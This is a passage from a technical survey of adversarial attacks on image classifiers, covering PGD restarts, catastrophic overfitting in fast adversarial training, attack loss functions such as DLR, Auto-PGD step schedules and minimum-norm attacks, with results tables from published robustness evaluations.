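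A run from a random start may have to travel farther than one from the original image, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. With 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of uniformly drawn points are in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. A run that starts there may need to cross to the opposite side, a distance of nearly 2ε. With ε = 0.5 and 20 steps, crossing the ball takes a step size of 0.05, twice the step size needed to reach the surface from the original image. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with steps of 2 under an L∞ bound of 8. Seven such steps add up to 14, slightly less than the full width of 16, and twenty add up to 40.

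Steps can also be too long. Under L2, if a step is much longer than ε, the new point after projection depends almost entirely on the latest gradient. Under L∞, a sign step of 2ε sends every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one of its two limits, wherever it was before. The search then jumps between corners of the ball and can never settle on a point in between. A shorter step avoids this but needs more repetitions, so some attacks reduce the step size automatically as they run.

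More steps do not help a run that is heading to the wrong local maximum. The two-pixel loss has a second, much lower maximum on the edge of the disc, at (−0.538, −0.843), where L is 0.37. A run that starts at (−0.5, −0.6) ends there and fails, however many steps it takes. With very small steps, this happens from every starting point where x₁ + x₂ is below −0.5, which is about 28% of the disc. Three independent random starts all end there only about 2% of the time. The original image is a good starting point here, so a single random start would be slightly riskier than starting from the image, and the advantage of random starts comes from using several.

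How much restarts find in practice varies with the model. Mądry and colleagues tested a robust digit classifier with ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% |

Both changes helped, and neither replaced the other. The 20 shorter runs were stronger than the single run of 100 steps, but they took eight times as many steps in total. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues gained almost nothing from restarts. Using PGD with ε = 4/255, they reduced a model's accuracy to 30.28% with one run and 30.18% with ten, a difference of about 50 images out of 50,000. Such a small gain is weak evidence that the model is robust, because every run may be getting stuck for the same reason.

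### Accuracy under FGSM and PGD

The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues show how much the number of steps can matter. They trained the same wide network in three ways, on ordinary images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, and attacked each version under an L∞ bound of 8/255:

| Trained on | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
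| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Under FGSM alone, the FGSM-trained network ranks first, 39 points ahead of the PGD-trained one. But seven steps of PGD make the FGSM-trained network misclassify every test image. The PGD-trained network loses much less accuracy under PGD, though its accuracy keeps falling after the seven steps used in its training, by 4.2 points over another thirteen steps.

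On recent models, extra steps beyond ten usually find little. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with more than twenty methods under the same conditions:

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.74% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 55.05% | 54.28% | 54.17% | 50.49% |
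| LIET, a one-step method | 56.69% | 56.12% | 55.97% | 49.99% |

For LIET, going from 10 to 50 PGD steps lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by a further 6. LIET leads PGD training with averaged weights by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. When accuracy stops falling as steps are added, only that kind of search has reached its limit, and a different attack may still lower accuracy further.

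### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM-trained network in the CIFAR-10 experiment was more accurate on attacked images (95.1%) than on unaltered ones (90.3%), although an attack should not raise accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this effect, which they called label leaking, on ImageNet. Their model trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images under FGSM with ε = 8/255. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its perturbation is so simple and predictable that the model can learn to recognise the label from it.

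The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, without using the correct label. The resulting model had an accuracy of 74.5% under the one-step attack with ε = 8/255, but only 3.0% when the attack took several small steps towards the same kind of target. An ordinarily trained model scored 1.8% under the iterated attack, so the training added almost no resistance to it.

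These results made one-step training look hopeless until 2020, when Wong and colleagues showed that it could work, and gave a name to the way in which it fails. In catastrophic overfitting, a model in training loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD, often within one pass through the training images (an epoch), while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises. They trained CIFAR-10 models on one-step examples with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

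| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 0.00% |

With a step size of 16/255, or 2ε, the perturbation always lands on a corner of the ball, as it does with plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues concluded that the model overfits when its training examples cover too little of the ball. Seven-step PGD training still did better, at 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

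Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected this explanation. They trained with ten steps of PGD but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so the model never trained on points in the interior. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. They think the random start helps mainly because it reduces the average L2 length of the perturbation, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of 10/255, the random start gives an average length close to that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with this shorter step and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start. At ε = 10/255, training with the random start still collapsed to 0% accuracy.

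They recorded a collapse in one FGSM training run. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step had been a good substitute for many. At the collapse, the gradients at nearby points stopped pointing in similar directions.

This suggests how a model can resist FGSM and fail against PGD. Training lowers the loss only at the single point that FGSM reaches, and nothing in the training objective limits the loss elsewhere in the ball. The weights can therefore change so that the loss surface bends sharply and the gradient at the original image leads FGSM to a corner where the model classifies correctly. Training then continues on examples that no longer fool the model, so the training loss does not reflect the errors that remain elsewhere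 in the ball. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and finds the high-loss regions that FGSM jumps over.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence of such bends. They used FGSM at other perturbation sizes to attack a collapsed model trained with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. A robust model could not behave like this, because the perturbations allowed at 6/255 include all those allowed at 2/255. They call the pattern epsilon overfitting. Ten years earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found that models trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, and they recommended drawing ε at random for each training image. Running FGSM at several sizes is therefore a low-compute way to expose this kind of collapse, which FGSM at the training size misses completely.

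*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. It compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants in training data so that the model links it to a class. In this account, a collapsed model has a separate internal pathway that responds to the perturbation, which fits well with label leaking. Further training on unaltered images, a common treatment for backdoors, relieved the collapse for a while, but it tended to come back. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same problem with another one-step attack, so it is not limited to the sign step.

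Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training does not undo the damage. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights, kept throughout training, retained 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Such a small difference in loss does little to push the optimiser back towards the averaged weights. This better explains why a collapse persists than why it begins, and a bent loss surface could still be the immediate cause.

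Several methods can now prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalise gradients that differ within the ball. Teymourian and colleagues shorten the training step when the loss surface starts to bend. They detect the bending by comparing two gradients that training already computes, and in one run this gave a warning about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with a step for a different norm. Combined with a random start and a penalty on inconsistent outputs, this step reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while the same combination with the sign step collapsed in one of three runs.

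Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Half of the underlying method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this rule. None of the four runs with it collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights. Pan acknowledges that four runs are few, and the result is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

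One-step training no longer justifies dismissing a model, but it does call for a careful check of the attack used to evaluate it. Zhao and colleagues measured one collapsed CIFAR-10 model's accuracy at 80.03% under FGSM, 11.40% under PGD-10, 6.75% under PGD-20, 3.74% under PGD-50 and 0.08% under AutoAttack. Ten steps revealed the collapse, but not its full extent. Three steps can be too few, as in Pan's experiment, where a collapsed model still had 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255. Three such steps from the original image cover at most 6/255 of the permitted 8/255, but this cannot be the whole explanation, since FGSM uses the full 8/255 and also fails.

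Even fifty steps are sometimes too few to expose a model that is not robust. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, three runs of a method called ELLE averaged 47.19% accuracy under PGD-50 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those AutoAttack figures. If so, the failed run still scored around 37% under PGD-50. Pan also describes a collapsed model that kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images, so a rule based on that accuracy would not have detected the collapse.

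## Loss functions and step-size schedules

An attacker can change how PGD searches by maximising a different function of the logits or by varying the step size during the run, whereas adding steps only extends the same search.

### Cross-entropy and the margin

The attacker wants a wrong prediction but cannot find one by following the gradient of the predicted class. That gradient is zero for almost every image, because a tiny change to a pixel value leaves the class unchanged. Attacks therefore maximise a smoother loss function that tends to rise as the image gets closer to being misclassified.

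Write z₁, …, z_C for the logits and p₁, …, p_C for the probabilities. Cross-entropy and its gradient are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

The first term of the gradient pushes the correct class's logit down. The sum pushes every wrong class's logit up in proportion to its probability, so the attack moves the input towards several classes at once. The loss value alone does not determine whether the model misclassifies the input. If a model assigns 0.30 to the correct class and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to three others, its prediction is right and its loss is 1.20. A two-class model that assigns 0.45 to the correct class is wrong, even though its loss is only 0.80.

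The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner is tied directly to the decision:

CW = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the largest logit. Its gradient involves only the correct class and the leading wrong class. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the margin equals the sum of ordinary cross-entropy and a cross-entropy loss targeted at the leading wrong class.

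### The scale of the logits

A prediction depends only on which logit is largest, so multiplying every logit by ten changes no prediction. It can still ruin an attack on cross-entropy. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to be unaffected:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ is the largest logit and z_π₃ the third largest. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the loss. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the image correctly, and is positive only when the model misclassifies it. The denominator uses z_π₃ because with z_π₂ in its place, the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image and its gradient would be zero.

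For three classes, the first of them correct, the losses are:

| Quantity | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (50, 30, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | First | First |
| Probability of the correct class, p_y | 0.867 | 0.999999998 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| p_y − 1, the weight on ∇ₓz_y | −0.133 | −0.000000002 |
| Margin | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The problem is rounding rather than the gradient's short length, which the sign step and the normalised L2 step both discard. Single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1, the weight becomes exactly 0, and the attack stops pushing the correct class down. With logits of (500, 300, 100), the probabilities of the wrong classes also round to zero, leaving no gradient. The margin is ten times as large in the second column, but its gradient keeps the same direction, so only a far more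 extreme factor could cause a problem.

Croce and Hein found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence based on neural level sets. They ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the attack much more effective, although it doesn't change the model's predictions. In their full evaluation, the model's accuracy was 79.67% under the attack using cross-entropy and 41.16% under the one using a targeted form of DLR.

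Small logits can also weaken an attack. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) multiplied logits by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 before running PGD. Two defences that weight their training images unequally tended to lose accuracy as the factor grew. The paper's own method did not show this trend, and its accuracy remained higher under scaled PGD than under AutoAttack, so trying a few scaling factors does not replace a stronger attack.

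*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses the effect as a defence. It multiplies the logits by a random factor at each query, so the objective fluctuates for a black-box attacker who relies on the scores. DLR should cancel this factor if it is the same for all classes within a query. An attacker who sees only probabilities can compute DLR from their logarithms, which differ from the logits by a constant.

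### Targeted losses

The margin and DLR losses both contain max_{i≠y} zᵢ, so an untargeted run moves the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. The allowed perturbation may be too small to reach that class, even if it could reach another.

Suppose the attacker controls a single change δ between −1 and 1, and the correct class's score exceeds class A's by 1 − 0.8δ and class B's by 2 + 2.5δ. At δ = 0, A is the closer class, so an untargeted attack starting there reduces the margin by increasing δ. It fails because A is still 0.2 behind at δ = 1. An attack targeted at B instead decreases δ to −1, where B is ahead by 0.5. The untargeted attack would find this error only if it started below about −0.3, where B is the closer class. In an image with thousands of values, a random start rarely lies far along the one direction that favours B, so restarting an untargeted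 attack is a poor substitute for running targeted ones.

For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π₁ − (z_π₃ + z_π₄)/2)

The new denominator also keeps the loss from being constant when the target t is the class with the third-largest logit. With the old denominator, z_π₁ − z_π₃, the loss would then be −1 wherever the model was right. With the new one, logits (5, 3, 1, −1) and the third class as target give a loss of −4/5 = −0.8, and the attack has a gradient to follow. The new loss needs at least four classes.

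They compared Auto-PGD, the attack described below, on untargeted DLR with five restarts and on targeted DLR with nine targets. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, and on ImageNet they are 9 of 999. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the models:

| Model | Norm and ε | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR |
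|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest drop | L∞, 8/255 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-100, pre-trained network | L∞, 8/255 | 31.66% | 28.48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | L∞, 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | L2, 0.5 | 74.94% | 72.91% |
| Handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues | L∞, 0.3 | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted runs on 35 of the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On handwritten digits, untargeted runs were stronger for six of the nine models. The targeted runs used more computation, with 900 iterations per image (100 for each of nine targets) against 500 for the five untargeted restarts. This could account for some of the one-point differences, but it probably doesn't explain a drop of 12 points, because a few more restarts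 of the same attack seldom lower accuracy that much.

### Auto-PGD

A step size that suits one model can be poor for another, and the best size also changes during a run. Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts it automatically and leaves only the number of iterations to the user. Croce and Hein built it as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε, the full width of the ball.
2. Take an ordinary projected step from the current point xₖ to a provisional point zₖ₊₁.
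3. Add momentum: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ). The move is three quarters of the new step plus a quarter of the previous move.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain iterations, called checkpoints, halve η if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
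6. After halving η, return to the recorded best point and continue from there.

The long first steps explore the ball, and the short later ones improve on the best point found. With a fixed step of 2ε, the attack would keep jumping between distant points, but Auto-PGD shortens its steps once the jumps no longer make progress. The second condition detects runs that cycle, in which many steps may raise the loss but none brings it above the previous best.

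For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is 22 iterations, and each later one is three iterations shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. The attack keeps its initial step size past the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If every checkpoint triggers a halving and ε is 8/255, the step size falls from 16/255 to 8/255 after iteration 22, to 1/255 after iteration 70, and to 0.125/255 after iteration 93.

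The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget. A 25-iteration run has its first checkpoint at iteration 6, so it differs from the first 25 iterations of a 100-iteration run. With a larger budget, the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Auto-PGD uses the same step directions as PGD under L∞ and L2. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes its L1 step as changing only the values where the gradient is largest.

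### Comparison with fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The six combined three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε) with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 was the version that most often gave the lowest accuracy. The table sets its average robust accuracy beside that of Auto-PGD:

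| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The choice of loss changes the result more than the choice of schedule. The automatic schedule lowers average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers it by 5.5 points under Auto-PGD. Ten of the 43 models account for essentially all of that 5.5-point drop. One of them had 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0.49% under DLR. On many of the others, untargeted DLR was slightly weaker than cross-entropy. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, accuracy was 46.03% under DLR and 44.56% under cross-entropy. DLR is best seen as a safeguard for models on which cross-entropy fails. On ordinary models, most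 of its advantage comes from the targeted form.

The margin loss is about as strong as the DLR loss on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points weaker and never more than 5 points stronger.

When Auto-PGD was clearly weaker than another attack, the stronger attack was usually PGD with an extreme step size of 2ε. With cross-entropy loss, one CIFAR-10 model kept 71.69% accuracy under PGD with steps of ε/10, 69.36% under Auto-PGD and 62.52% under PGD with steps of 2ε.Such long steps amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient, which works better when the loss surface is too irregular for gradient ascent.

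The step-size schedule hardly matters under L2. On each of five CIFAR-10 models attacked with cross-entropy loss and ε = 0.5, Auto-PGD and all six versions of PGD gave results within about 0.2 points of each other.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) dispute the ranking. They found that PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 often matched or beat Auto-PGD, sometimes by more than ten points. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. But Croce and Hein had measured 61.47% with Auto-PGD on the same model, with the same loss, ε and number of iterations. The gap of about eight points between the two Auto-PGD results suggests a fault in the later run. On the models where no such gap appears, PGD and Auto-PGD are within about a point of each other. Xie and colleagues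 found similarly small differences on newer models. They attacked 29 leading models from RobustBench with 100 steps of each attack on cross-entropy, and the results never differed by more than about 0.4 points.

### Iteration counts as a measure of strength

With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are very small. A higher iteration count, such as the 100 in "PGD-100", therefore does not necessarily make the test stronger.

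Doldo and colleagues show how a PGD run can get stuck in a cycle. If the loss peaks where a pixel value has changed by 0.1ε and the step is 0.25ε, the change alternates between 0 and 0.25ε. Plain PGD has no memory and no randomness after its start, so once it revisits a perturbation it repeats the same path. They ran the attack for up to 1,000 iterations on 12 models from RobustBench, stopping each run as soon as a perturbation recurred, and measured the same accuracy as with the full runs. On eight of the models, at least half of the images that survived the attack were in a cycle by iteration 88, so the remaining 900 or so iterations could not have found an adversarial example for them. Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations. However, cycles were rare on two CIFAR-100 models, and some images need a very long search.

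Running many more iterations can also gain very little. The developers of one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's evaluation had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81% under a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss reached 52.85% with 900 iterations per image.

An attack with more steps can be weaker. On cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found multi-step PGD with a step size of 0.01 weaker than single-step FGSM. PGD overtook FGSM only when the step size reached 0.05, because the smaller steps did not cover enough of the permitted distance at the larger values of ε.

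The number of iterations is not enough to compare two attacks, because their strength also depends on the loss. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the level-set model with 100 iterations and the same schedule for each loss. The model's accuracy under attack was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.07% with the margin loss.

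The number of steps matters once the loss and schedule are fixed, especially with Auto-PGD, whose checkpoints depend on it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of the standard 100, tested on a quarter of the images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Because all three changes were made together, it is unclear how much of that difference came from using fewer steps.

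The average loss an attack reaches is a poor measure of a model's robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded cross-entropy over 20 steps of PGD and found that it rose early and then saturated. Two adversarially trained models ended with average losses only 0.052 apart, although their robust accuracies differed clearly.

### Newer losses and schedules

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but, before each step, divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits (5, 3, 1) and (50, 30, 10), with gaps of 2 and 20, both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), so the correct class has a probability of 0.67 in both cases and the gradient does not vanish. An earlier loss, MIFPE, uses only this rescaling. The new version, T-MIFPE, also multiplies the rescaled logits by a factor t*, recomputed at every iteration to minimize the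 relative rounding error. For these logits t* is about 1.15, so it changes little. On 15 CIFAR-10 models under L∞, T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points.

Compared with the older losses the gains are larger. The table gives robust accuracy after 100 iterations, with AutoAttack's result, which takes at least 4,900 iterations, for reference:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
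|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, Wong and colleagues | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| ImageNet, L∞, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.08% | 29.22% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, WideResNet-70-16 | 81.71% | 80.93% | 80.94% | 80.57% | 80.53% |

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding errors. This explanation fits the level-set model but is probably incomplete for other models. The margin loss avoids this kind of rounding because it contains no exponentials, yet it was two points weaker than T-MIFPE on Wong and colleagues' network. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class receives in the gradient, which could help even with exact arithmetic.

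Xie and colleagues take the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

PM = max_{i≠y} pᵢ − p_y

The gradient of this loss combines cross-entropy, weighted by p_y, with cross-entropy targeted at the leading wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. On the 29 models tested, replacing cross-entropy with this loss in PGD lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.4 points. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. However, large logits can make the gradient vanish, much as they do for cross-entropy. With logits of (50, 30, 10), for example, the probabilities are almost exactly 1 and 0. The leading RobustBench models evidently do not have this problem, but a new defence might.

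Both groups use a simpler schedule than Auto-PGD's. Their step size follows a cosine curve from 2ε to nearly zero, regardless of how the loss changes. Xie and colleagues run this schedule twice within 100 steps. The first 25 steps use only one of the two probabilities, to find a good starting point, and the remaining 75 use the full probability margin. The complete attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Splitting the 100 steps into five restarts weakened the attack, raising one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack from 67.72% to 68.18%.

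Others have proposed replacing the sign step itself. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that PGD with sign steps is ordinary gradient ascent with an implied step size for each value, and that it need not converge even on convex problems. The paper instead scales the step for each value by its accumulated past gradients, as the AdaGrad optimiser does in training. Xie and colleagues tested a related idea, replacing sign steps with the Adam optimiser, and nearly every attack became weaker. Plain PGD on cross-entropy, for example, left one model at 72.26% accuracy, compared with 70.65% using sign steps. They tried only one learning rate, so this result does not rule out adaptive scaling in general.

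On some models, an attack with a good loss and step-size schedule breaks nearly every image that other methods can break. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on targeted DLR before two attacks of other kinds, and on Pan's models those two broke no further images. On other models, a full suite still breaks many more images than a single attack with a good loss. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained to enlarge the distance between images and the decision boundary kept 47.05% accuracy under T-MIFPE but 39.76% under AutoAttack.

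## Smallest-perturbation attacks and comparison at equal cost

PGD, Auto-PGD and their variants are fixed-budget attacks. The tester chooses ε, and the attack searches for any perturbation no larger than ε that makes the model err. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err and returns its size as the result, so the tester doesn't have to choose ε.

### The minimum-norm problem

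A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

and a minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

Fixed-budget attacks limit the perturbation's size, while minimum-norm attacks minimize it and make misclassification the constraint. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains that this makes the problem harder. A fixed-budget attack can project back into the ball of allowed perturbations, but the region where the model errs has no such simple shape, so no formula gives the nearest point in it. The predicted class gives no useful gradient either. Every minimum-norm attack therefore needs a substitute for the misclassification constraint, and these attacks differ mainly in which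 one they use.

A fixed-budget attack that runs to its last step keeps raising the loss, so its adversarial examples can lie deep inside a wrong class. A minimum-norm attack tends to end just past the decision boundary, the surface on which the correct class and a wrong one have equal scores. Rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can push such an example back across the boundary. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, consider it a mistake that most attacks ignore this rounding, because a real attacker has to submit an image file. They round the results in their own tests.

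### From one distance per image to a whole curve

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds for image x. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, d(x) is 0, and if the attack finds nothing, it is infinite. Robust accuracy at any ε is then

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

and the plot of ρ against ε is the robustness-perturbation curve.

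Suppose an L2 attack on five images finds distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. These five numbers determine the curve:

| ε | Images with d(x) > ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0% |

A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 would give only the 40% in the fourth row, and would not show whether the two surviving images fail at 0.51 or at 5. To compare AutoAttack with minimum-norm attacks over the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues had to run AutoAttack at ten values of ε for each model and draw straight lines between the results.

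The area under the curve equals the average distance, which here is (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 1.1)/5 = 0.48. A stronger attack finds shorter distances, so the area under its curve is smaller. Like robust accuracy measured at a single ε, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

Maho and colleagues summarize the curve of accuracy against perturbation size with a single number, the half-distortion, which is the size at which accuracy falls to half its initial value. They chose it because accuracy fell roughly exponentially with perturbation size on the models they tried, and the exponential explained 99% of the variation on average. They measure size as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet images had a half-distortion of 0.10, and an adversarially trained one had 2.56. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, these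 correspond to L2 sizes of about 0.15 and 3.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. The half-distortion does not depend on a reference ε, but it does not show whether two models' curves cross.

### A penalty with a weight: Carlini–Wagner

The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces the misclassification constraint with a penalty. For L2 it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ, 0 )

The second term is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it becomes zero once the model misclassifies the input. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as a rescaled tanh, a function whose output always stays in that range.

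Whether the attack succeeds then depends on the weight c. For an image with a single value and a lead of 1 − 2δ, the boundary is at δ = 0.5. With c = 0.3, the sum δ² + 0.3(1 − 2δ) is smallest at δ = 0.3, where the correct class still leads by 0.4, so the attack fails. Any c of 0.5 or more moves the minimum to the boundary. If the lead instead falls five times as fast, as 1 − 10δ, a c of 0.02 is enough, which is 25 times smaller.

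On real networks the range is much wider. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits, the best c varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed larger values. Using a very large c for every image tends to produce larger perturbations, because the penalty dominates the early steps and directs them towards the quickest error instead of the nearest one. The attack therefore searches for c separately on each image, and runs a complete optimisation for every value it tries.

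Some later attacks avoid the repeated runs by adjusting the weight as they go. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian (a penalty whose weight the algorithm corrects after each step), and the primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD update the weight and the perturbation together.

### A radius that shrinks and grows: DDN and FMN

Rony and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), keeps a radius and repeats three operations:

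1. Take a step of length α along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy.
2. Multiply the radius by 1 − γ if the model misclassified the point before the step, and by 1 + γ if it did not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius, and clip the image to valid pixel values.

PGD's projection changes a perturbation only if it lies outside the ball, but DDN's projection moves every perturbation to the ball's surface. In DDN, the gradient therefore controls only the perturbation's direction, and the model's prediction controls its size. Normalising the gradient matters because cross-entropy often starts near zero and rises by several orders of magnitude during the search.

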